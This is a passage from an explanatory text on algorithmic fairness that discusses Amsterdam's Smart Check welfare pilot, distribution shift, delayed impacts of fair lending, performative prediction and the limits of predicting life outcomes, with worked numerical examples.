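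As with redacted applications, a model can treat matched résumés identically and still put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, all equally able, and 5 of the men and 20 of the women have been out of work for more than a year. A model rejects everyone with such a gap. Swapping the names changes no decisions, so the model passes the test, yet it rejects four times as many women as men. The woman with the fourteen-month gap would get the same decision under a man's name, but we can't tell from the test whether that decision was right.

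The test relies on the assumption that identical résumés mean identical merit, a version of what Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Some human employers instead infer greater ability from the same credentials when they think an applicant had to overcome more to earn them. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in post-trained models, which gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. But the models also penalized these three groups more heavily than others when a profile left out work experience. In both cases, the models may be using group membership as a proxy for missing facts, as in Isley and colleagues' public-service example. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate.

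## Corrected models in use: new applicants, later years and feedback

Developers correct a model using records they already have, then apply it to people who aren't in those records. These people may differ from the earlier ones, conditions may have changed, and the model's own decisions can affect outcomes. Any of these can undo a correction that worked in testing. There is an unusually open record of one such failure in Amsterdam, where the city built a model to screen welfare applications, corrected it by reweighing, and tried it on real applicants in 2023.

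### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

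The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The model gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

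The labels came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in them. The city admitted that judging a case "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population in ordinary practice.

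For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
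| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to get a wrongful flag as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. By the measure in the third row, Dutch applicants were worse off, because flags on them were more often mistaken.

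The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organizations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighed the training data by nationality, using Kamiran and Calders's method. Among applicants who merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the others they did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the reweighing also substantially widened the gap in the third row of the table. Full-time parents already had a higher rate of wrongful flags than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The developers did not try to correct the difference between men and women.

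In March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and advocates asked the city to drop the pilot, calling it disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, stating in the register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic. It also promised to monitor the model closely.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but in November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger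 Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and screening went back to the caseworkers. The city estimated that the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

The register dates the pilot to April to July 2023, but Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the final end of the project in the fall of 2024. The accounts also disagree about the caseworkers' role, which is more important. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening. If the model did replace it, the comparison with caseworkers relies on their earlier performance with other applicants.

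### Could the reversal have been chance?

Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. For nationality, at least, the reversal was a little smaller than it sounds. The original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but reweighing had already closed most of that gap in testing. In the pilot, the reweighted model therefore went from roughly no gap to a bias against Dutch applicants.

Chance could account for some of this because the pilot was small. The accounts give no margins of error, but as a rough check, suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, so the model would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. If it were equally likely to make this mistake about either sex, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

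The change from the first test is harder to attribute to luck, because men were at a disadvantage in that test even after reweighing. If the first test was about as noisy as the pilot, a change this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the city's figures divided applicants in eight ways, by sex, nationality, age and parenthood. If those eight comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one changing that much would be better than one in four. Luck could therefore explain the result for sex. It is a less plausible explanation for nationality, where Lighthouse Reports describes the pilot gap as substantial.

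### A different mix of cases

The other main possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the people or conditions in the training data and those in which the model is used. The mix of inputs can change, as when a bank starts to attract younger customers. The share of good outcomes can change, as in a recession. The meaning of an input can also change. An employer can infer less about an applicant from a gap in employment that began during a wave of layoffs than from one that began when jobs were plentiful.

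Smart Check clearly faced the second kind. If a model learns from data in which half of the cases merit investigation, its scores are too high wherever such cases are rarer. When nothing else differs, the correction is

true odds = model's odds × (odds in ordinary practice / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If 7% of ordinary applications merit investigation, multiplying those odds by 0.07 / 0.93 gives about 0.096 to 1, or a probability of 9%. The city was therefore flagging people whose applications were probably fine. To flag only those with a real probability of at least 56%, it would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94.

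This explains much of the excess in flags, which Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could easily have fixed. But it doesn't explain why the mistakes affected women and Dutch applicants more.

However, a correction can overshoot when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose 60% of a lender's past male applicants had strong files, compared with 40% of the women. The lender approves every strong file and, to even out the rates, a third of the women's weak files, so both groups have a 60% approval rate. The next year, half of the applicants of each sex have strong files. The same rule now approves 50% of the men and 67% of the women, so the gap that favored men before the correction now favors women.

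Something similar could have happened in Amsterdam, because the table indirectly shows that the cases used for the correction were unlike the ordinary flow of applications. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. About 40% of non-Dutch applicants therefore did not merit investigation, and 60% did. By the same calculation, 47% of Dutch applicants merited it. If the difference between nationalities was large in cases like these but small among ordinary applicants, reweighing to offset it would have overcorrected. Reweighing could also have changed the gap between men and women, since it evidently affected parents.

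A third possibility is that the staff's judgments changed. A flag counted as wrong when an employee decided that the application was in order. An employee who finds fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants' papers will record fewer wrongful flags for them, so Dutch applicants will appear to be wrongly flagged more often. That would fit both the caseworkers' results and the pilot's. It fits the first test badly, because experts also judged those flags, yet non-Dutch applicants appeared to be wrongly flagged more often. But those experts knew that nothing depended on their answers, and may have judged differently as a result.

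The mismatch in the share of suspicious cases is the best-supported cause of the poor performance. A small sample combined with a different mix of applicants seems the most plausible explanation for the reversal, but the evidence can't rule out the other explanations.

### Corrections moved between states and years

One city's pilot can't show how often corrections fail to carry over. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a much larger test from American census surveys. The main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with a separate dataset for each state and year from 2014 to 2018. They trained a model and applied three corrections meant to produce demographic parity. One rewrote the inputs, another constrained the model during training, and the third adjusted each group's cutoff afterward.

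The same correction had very different effects in different states. Rewriting the inputs cut the gap between groups by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the cutoffs lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. When Ding and colleagues trained and corrected a model in one state and used it in another, its accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse. A model that had demographic parity in the state where it was trained often lost it in another.

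Performance deteriorated much less over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate when tested on each year through 2018, but the gap between groups hardly changed, and models that had demographic parity in 2014 kept it. This is good news for a lender worried that a correction will wear off within a few years. We would expect this result if the mix of people stayed much the same, because demographic parity doesn't depend on outcomes. The years from 2014 to 2018 were also fairly calm, so a recession or a pandemic would be a harder test.

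They also found that results depend on whether a developer applies the correction nationally or state by state. With one set of cutoffs for the whole country, the gap between White and Black people fell from 17.7 to 0.3 points, with 79.2% accuracy. Separate corrections in each state reduced the gap by about as much and were a point more accurate. A bank with branches in several states has to choose between these approaches, and the national gap can average zero even when gaps in different places run in opposite directions.

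The label can also shift. Much of the research on debiasing has used a 1994 dataset with the same $50,000 income threshold. That year, the threshold was higher than the incomes of 76% of all earners, 88% of Black earners and 89% of women. Ding and colleagues moved the threshold and found that corrections reduced accuracy much more when it was near $25,000. As wages rise, a threshold fixed in dollars effectively moves too, because it falls relative to incomes.

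More data did not solve the problem. With a 2018 dataset about 32 times as large as the 1994 one, the model correctly identified a larger share of high earners in both groups, but the gap in that share between White and Black high earners grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 bought much less in 2018, but it doesn't support the hope that bigger, newer datasets will close such gaps by themselves.

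*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why a correction can behave so differently from one population to another. The study applied reweighing to 3,000 simulated datasets, varying the size of one group and how common the predicted event was in it. The labels were correct, so there was no prejudice to repair. The worst case was a minority group in which the event was more common, at 13.5% compared with 10% for everyone else. After reweighing, the share of that group's cases that the model missed was 6 percentage points higher, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from making the model worse for the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

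A missed case in medicine may leave a patient without care, but in Amsterdam it meant that someone escaped an investigation, so the same shift would have helped the minority and moved the burden of investigation to others. In both settings, the size of the effect depends on how large a group is and how common the event is in it, and both can change after the developer has set the weights.

### When a loan lowers the borrower's score

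In Ding and colleagues' data, nobody's income depended on the model's predictions. A lending decision, however, changes the borrower's situation. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how fairness corrections affect credit scores after one round of lending decisions.

Suppose a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For a borrower with probability p of repaying, the expected change is

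75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150

The borrower's expected change is zero when p, the probability of repayment, is two thirds. At 80%, the borrower can expect to gain 30 points. At 60%, the borrower will probably repay but can expect to lose 15 points (45 − 60).

The average change for a group is the sum of these changes for everyone who gets a loan, divided by the number of people in the group, because the model treats a refusal as leaving the score unchanged. In the lender example in the first section, 20 of group B's 100 applicants had an 80% chance of repaying and 80 had a 20% chance. If the lender approves only the first 20, the group's average score rises by 6 points. Demographic parity required 30 more loans to people with a 20% chance, each of whom can expect to lose 105 points. With those loans included, the group's average falls by 25.5 points. The correction was meant to help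 group B, but a model that uses these lower scores next year will rate the group lower.

Equal opportunity would do even more damage here, because approving the same share of reliable borrowers as in group A would take about 48 extra loans and lower the average score by 44 points. But Liu and colleagues prove that either criterion can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that in some cases demographic parity lowers it while equal opportunity doesn't.

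As a lender approves more applicants from a group, starting with the safest, the group's average score first rises, then levels off, then falls, and may end up below where it started. A lender that seeks only profit tends to stop while the average is still rising. If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a repaid loan earns it $1,000, an applicant must have at least an 83% chance of repaying for the lender to break even. Lending to someone with a 75% chance loses $500 on average, but the borrower can expect to gain almost 19 points. A mild correction that extends loans to such borrowers helps the group, but a strong one can extend them to people whom the loan is likely to hurt.

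Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and the results matched. They also found that the case for corrections is stronger when the lender underestimates a group's chance of repaying. If the 80 people in group B with low scores really had a 75% chance of repaying, each extra loan would raise the group's average score. The effect of the same 30 loans therefore depends on whether the low scores are accurate, which the lender may not be able to tell from its records.

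A credit score is a narrow measure of how someone is doing. A borrower who defaults on a car loan may still have used the car to get to work for two years, but the formula does not count that benefit. The analysis covers only a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could aim directly to improve scores and accept somewhat lower profits, but only if it can predict how loans will change those scores.

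*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method called ELF, which needs no formula for the effect of a decision. It learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, such as how much they saved. A lender can use ELF only after following borrowers long enough to collect those records.

### Models that change the data they learn from

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named the general problem "performative prediction", meaning prediction in which the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. If θ stands for a model's settings, the data come from a distribution D(θ), so changing the model changes the people or outcomes in the data it handles next. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution D.

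An obvious response is to keep retraining the model on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces yields the same model. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. Under those conditions, the stable model is also close to the one that would have the lowest error on the data it produces. If the conditions don't hold, repeated retraining may never reach a stable model.

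A stable model predicts accurately, but it can do so by making its predictions come true. Suppose a lender charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and the higher payments push some borrowers into default. Two groups have the same basic risk of 10%. People in group A have savings, so each extra point of predicted risk adds only 0.2 points to their actual risk. In group B, where few people have savings, it adds 0.5:

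actual risk = 10% + 0.2 × predicted risk (group A)

actual risk = 10% + 0.5 × predicted risk (group B)

The lender starts with a debiased model that predicts 10% for both groups, and then retrains after each round of loans.

| | Group A: predicted | Group A: actual | Group B: predicted | Group B: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Second round | 12% | 12.4% | 15% | 17.5% |
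| Third round | 12.4% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Eventually | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% | 20% |

The effect of the correction eventually disappears. The final model is calibrated for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. But the price of the loan causes half of group B's defaults, and retraining again would not change that. The lender could reduce the difference in default rates by changing how it lends rather than the training data. It could keep its first-round prices, which would hold the default rates at 12% and 15%, or help borrowers through a bad month.

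Inspections can create another kind of feedback loop. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that checking one group more often uncovers more violations in it, which can give a distorted and stigmatizing picture of that group. Suppose 5% of claims contain an error in each of two groups of 1,000 people. An agency that checks 400 people in one group and 100 in the other will find 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If it trains a model on errors found per resident, the first group looks four times as risky and is checked even more. Training on errors found per check would not start the loop if the agency picked people at random within each group, because the rate would be 5% in both, but agencies usually pick people who look suspicious.

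### What retraining and monitoring can do

Retraining is a good remedy for slow drift. It could restore the accuracy that Ding and colleagues' models lost over four years, and a lender whose applicants have changed can recalculate its weights and cutoffs. It does nothing about labels that were biased all along. (Retraining only on approved borrowers has problems of its own, described in "Outcomes known only for people who were hired or approved".)

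Retraining also works with a delay. A lender that predicts defaults over two years must wait two years to learn how this month's borrowers turned out. If the depot closes next spring, the missed payments will enter the data after that, and the retrained model will be better at judging depot workers who apply later, but the man with the car loan will already have defaulted.

A lender can monitor a model without waiting for repayments by comparing this month's applicants and approval rates with those in the training data. A sudden change means the old test results may no longer apply, though it doesn't show that the model has become unfair. In Amsterdam, monitoring worked in one respect, because the city noticed the new gaps after about 1,600 applications and stopped.

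Small gaps take a long time to confirm, however. Under the same assumptions as before, the city would have needed about 4,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 15% and 18.3%. At the pilot's pace of roughly 1,600 applications in three months, this would have taken seven or eight months, so de Koning's request for another year was statistically reasonable. Detecting a similar gap for a smaller group, such as migrant mothers, would have taken much longer. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighing by nationality could fail to correct bias against such combined groups and that this bias would be hard to detect. Waiting would also have exposed more people to a model that might be treating them unfairly.

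Selective labels also limit monitoring. The investigators could count the applications Smart Check wrongly flagged, but they learned much less about the errors it missed. To compare missed errors between groups, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of the applications it had not flagged. That would have meant investigating more innocent people, which Smart Check was supposed to prevent.

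## Circumstances outside the record, and whether people judge them better

Even if a lender had accurate labels, knew how every past applicant had turned out, and drew its new applicants from the same population, it would misjudge some of them, because people with identical files go on to lead different lives. Social scientists have measured how much this matters, using records far more detailed than a credit file or a résumé.

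### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. By the time the children were nine, researchers had surveyed the families five times, questioned teachers, visited homes and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to predict six outcomes for these families when the children were 15. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's eviction and material hardship, and the main caregiver's job loss and job training.

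Competitors received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, along with the outcomes for half of them. They had to predict outcomes for the rest, which the organizers kept back. The organizers scored the 160 valid entries with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for every child scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 for grades means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade every time.

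A simple model with four inputs did nearly as well. Three were the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

These six outcomes apparently weren't unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tried up to 15,160 models on each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median score was 0.03. The exceptions were mostly things that tend to persist, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

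Lending is probably closer to the exceptions, because past missed payments strongly resemble the outcome a lender wants to predict. Hiring may be harder, since a recruit often has no record of doing the same job for the same manager at the same firm.

### What the records missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why predictions had been wrong. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The lead interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

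Some of the events they heard about happened after the data ended. Bella had a happy childhood and two employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, working in the dining room where his parents could see him. In the one term that counted for the prediction, he worked in the basement and played video games. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother brought him back upstairs. The 1.75 used as his label was accurate but a poor measure of what kind of student he was.

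Other facts existed at the time, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbor got the girl ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Lola averaged 3.75, well above the 3.04 the model predicted.

The survey had also recorded some facts too coarsely. At age nine, Hennessey told the researchers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In the later interview she described physical fights and times when her mother had put her out of the house. The model could not distinguish her relationship with her mother from that of other children who gave the same answer.

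Explanations like these are easy to find in hindsight, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the surprises. Their more discouraging finding is that the interviews did not reveal a short list of questions to add to the questionnaire, because what mattered differed from family to family.

### What more data can and cannot remove

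Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of any prediction into two parts. Take everyone who has the same record. A prediction about one of them can be wrong because that person's outcome differs from the average for people with that record, or because the model has estimated the average badly. Over the whole population,

expected squared error = variation among people with the same record + squared error in estimating their average

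They call the first part irreducible error and the second part learning error.

Suppose ten borrowers have the same file and eight of them will repay. The best possible prediction is 80% for all ten. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the average squared error is 0.16. A model trained on prejudiced records might predict 60% instead, which raises the error to 0.20. Debiasing can remove the extra 0.04 but not the original 0.16.

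The error is irreducible only if the bank has nothing beyond that record. If the bank asks about family support, it might learn that five of the ten have it and that all five repay, while only three of the other five do. It can then predict a 100% chance of repayment for the first five and 60% for the rest, which lowers the error to 0.12.

So "more data" can mean different things, with different effects:

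| What the lender adds | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Records of more people | Stays the same | Falls |
| More facts about each person | Falls | May rise |
| Both | Falls | May rise or fall |

Adding facts can increase learning error because each new fact divides people into smaller groups. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are far more possible records than people who have ever lived, so a model has to base its guesses on people who are only roughly similar.

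### Population registers and language models

A Dutch competition tested whether a whole country's records would do better. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In the competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One part of the contest used government registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties, and the other used a small survey.

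| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share of new parents whom the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted births that happened | 55% | 91% |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model also made smaller errors when the researchers tested both models on the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking respondents whether and when they intended to have children, which no register records.

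The register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people, so the amount of data was not the main limit. Newer methods didn't help much either. A language model that read life histories as text scored slightly below a conventional method that combines many decision trees. These entries date from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A better model can reduce learning error but can't supply intentions missing from the records.

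Language models have done better on another task. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained one on the histories of about 65,000 Germans and asked it which event would come next in a person's life. It named the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional model. It made a large gain in timing, getting both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. But the task assumes that some event is coming, whereas a lender would need to know whether a borrower will lose his job at all. Some events are also easier to predict because they follow a timetable, as the end of military service follows its start.

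The strongest evidence that the Challenge was too pessimistic comes from *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025), which used a different kind of information. In 1969, British 11-year-olds wrote essays of about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". A model that combined these essays with teachers' ratings and genetic data scored 0.38 in predicting how much education the children would have by age 33, while a model based on family background scored 0.18. The right information can therefore double a score, but most of the variation between people still remains unexplained.

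Length of life has also proved hard to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Individual-Level Longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models that used more than 150 inputs and found the machine-learning methods about as accurate as older statistical ones.

### Equal error rates and individual mistakes

A model can be right about a group's average and badly wrong about its members, because averages are much easier to estimate than individual outcomes. Suppose grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With 2,000 children, a researcher can usually estimate the average to within 0.03 points, but half the children will have grades at least 0.47 points from the average.

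Fairness audits compare averages of this kind. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 reliable borrowers, and the lender refuses 20 from each. Both groups have the same rate of wrongful refusal, and with enough borrowers an auditor could confirm this precisely. The man whose sister would have covered his rent may still be among those refused. Equalizing the rates means the lender turns away the same share of reliable people in each group, but it doesn't help the lender recognize them.

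Overall accuracy can hide large errors about the people who experience the outcome being predicted. In *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, Kuikka (2026) used Finnish registers to predict long-term unemployment. The models' correct predictions were mainly about people who had jobs, while most predictions about the unemployed were wrong. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the large errors in predicting eviction and job loss were also concentrated among the families that experienced those events.

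Switching to another model may not help the people whom the first one misjudged. In the Challenge, the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the technique, and a few children had outcomes that no team predicted correctly. In the Dutch registers, all five of the best models missed the same 21% of new parents. If a file omits what matters about a borrower, a second lender using the same file will probably make the same mistake, even if its model was debiased differently.

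### When managers overrule a test

Recruiters and loan officers can ask applicants about circumstances missing from the file, such as the reason for a fourteen-month gap in employment, so many people expect them to correct the model where the file is misleading. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) tested this idea in *Discretion in Hiring*, using data from 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and a formula rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

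The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, making one standard deviation more exceptions was associated with hiring workers who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

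Some applicants whom a manager passed over joined the firm in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

Length of stay is a doubtful label, as earlier examples showed, and managers might have accepted shorter stays to get more productive people. But at the firms that also recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive hires. The data also left out job offers, which is a more awkward problem, because a manager who hired a yellow after every green had declined would look as if he had overruled the test. The result held when the researchers kept only applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs.

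The study did not randomly assign discretion, and its average result could include some very good exceptions. But it is strong evidence against assuming that managers overrule a test mainly because they know better. The firms also gained less from testing where managers overruled it more often. Introducing the test lengthened employees' stays in the job by about 26% at locations with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

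Judges see defendants in person, but they may not make better decisions than a model. Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that a model making bail decisions could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40%, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. The estimate is subject to the selective labels problem, because nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Hoffman and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with psychological research, including a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and others, on how formulas can reduce human error and bias.

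### What people can add

Formulas don't always predict better than people. Courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk score based on over 130 facts, about more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

Wolfram's British data contain better evidence that people notice useful things. Teachers' ratings of the 11-year-olds scored 0.29 in predicting their final education, slightly above the essays (0.26) and well above the genetic data (0.19). Combining the three gave the best result, so the teachers' ratings evidently contained information that the essays and genetic data did not. Some of the ratings' accuracy may have been self-fulfilling, if a teacher's opinion affected a pupil's later schooling. Teachers also see a pupil for months, while a recruiter may have only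 an hour with a candidate.

The teachers also had a different job from the hiring managers. They rated each child on fixed scales, and a formula weighted the ratings, while the managers weighed the information themselves. An employer could copy the teachers' arrangement by having interviewers record specific observations and using a model to combine them with the rest of the file. The model would still need a sound label, or it would learn to reward any prejudices reflected in both the interviewers' observations and the label.

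In lending, people call this kind of knowledge soft information. It is what a loan officer learns from visits, conversations and local reputation. The case for using it seems strongest for small businesses. A bakery with two years of untidy accounts looks risky on paper, but an officer who knows its suppliers and watched the owner get through a bad winter may have good reason to lend. Bakker and colleagues also suggest extra information of some sort as one possible explanation for why the credit score's miscalibration seemed to disappear among mortgage applicants.

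Soft information can also be a proxy for group membership. Hoffman and colleagues mention a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. A loan officer's feeling that somebody is "solid" could likewise come from shared interests.

Even real insight may not justify overruling a model. Suppose a default costs the bank $5,000, a repaid loan earns it $1,000, and 65% of the applicants the model refuses would repay. An officer approves 20 of them, and 15 repay. A random pick would average 13, so the officer has done better than chance, but the bank still loses $10,000. If 18 had repaid, it would have gained $8,000.

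A bank can run this check on loans that an officer approved against the model's recommendation. It can't do the same when the officer refuses someone the model would have approved, because it never learns whether that person would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

### Facts a lender could collect and facts nobody has

Talking to applicants helps only when it reveals circumstances missing from the record, and many of these are left out for good reasons. The organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge withheld genetic and geographic data to protect the families' privacy. The Dutch competition left out medical prescriptions, treatments and health costs. Including these data might have made the predictions more accurate, but few people would want an employer or a bank to use them.

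Context often also concerns someone other than the applicant. To verify that the sister would help with the rent, the bank would have to look at her finances, though she hasn't asked it for anything. An employer who asks about the gap learns about a father's illness and that the applicant cares for relatives. More women than men do this, so the answer could become a new proxy for sex. Since Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions, a lender would have to ask everyone many intrusive questions, each of which would help only a few people.

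Applicants could instead volunteer what they think relevant. This is less intrusive, but it isn't free for those who stay silent. Suppose ten applicants have long gaps, and on average people like them go on to earn a performance rating of 3.0. Four were caring for a relative and will average 3.5. Once those four explain themselves, the employer's best estimate for the other six drops to about 2.7. One of the six may have been ill and not want to discuss it, and he now has to choose between his privacy and a lower score. (Rights to an explanation and an appeal come under "Whether fairness belongs to the data, the model or the whole decision process".)

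Future context can't be collected in advance. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate how much of it is luck in the case of births. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and the chances of conception and pregnancy determined who had a child. A model with perfect data on the first three would identify only 83–99% of new parents, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model identified 66%, so biological luck accounts for only part of the shortfall. But the simulation assumed that nobody separates, changes their mind or puts off having children, all of which make real lives harder to predict.

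People have no advantage over models here. An interviewer who met Bella at nine could have learned a lot about her family without learning that her father would die. Shorter forecasts are safer, as Lundberg and colleagues note, because they leave less time for such events. A bank that reviews an overdraft every year has to look only twelve months ahead, while a car loan commits the bank and the borrower for much longer.

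## Whether fairness belongs to the data, the model or the whole decision process

A hiring model usually scores applicants, and people decide whom to interview and how many to hire. Suppose a debiased model recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interviews, which satisfies demographic parity. The manager interviews all 40 men but skips 10 of the 40 women because he assumes they will soon leave to have children. The interview rates are then 40% for men and 30% for women. The women's rate has fallen below four fifths of the men's, although the model has not changed.

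A developer can promise that certain cutoffs will keep the gap between groups below a given size, but the promise fails once a judge or manager follows the recommendations only some of the time. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this the framing trap. The paper concludes that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment, and that applying the word to a tool on its own is a category error. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier worked out the mathematical account of constructs and observations, so the objection comes partly from people who use formal definitions themselves.

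*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) cites a study of Kentucky, where judges began to use a risk score when setting bail. The study found that White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the score was more racially biased than the judges. Within a county, the two groups benefited about equally.

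Suppose 80% of White defendants and 20% of Black defendants live in rural counties, and release rates rise by 20 points in those counties and by 5 points in the cities. The overall rise is then 17 points for White defendants (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) and 8 points for Black defendants, a gap whose cause nobody could find by examining the score.

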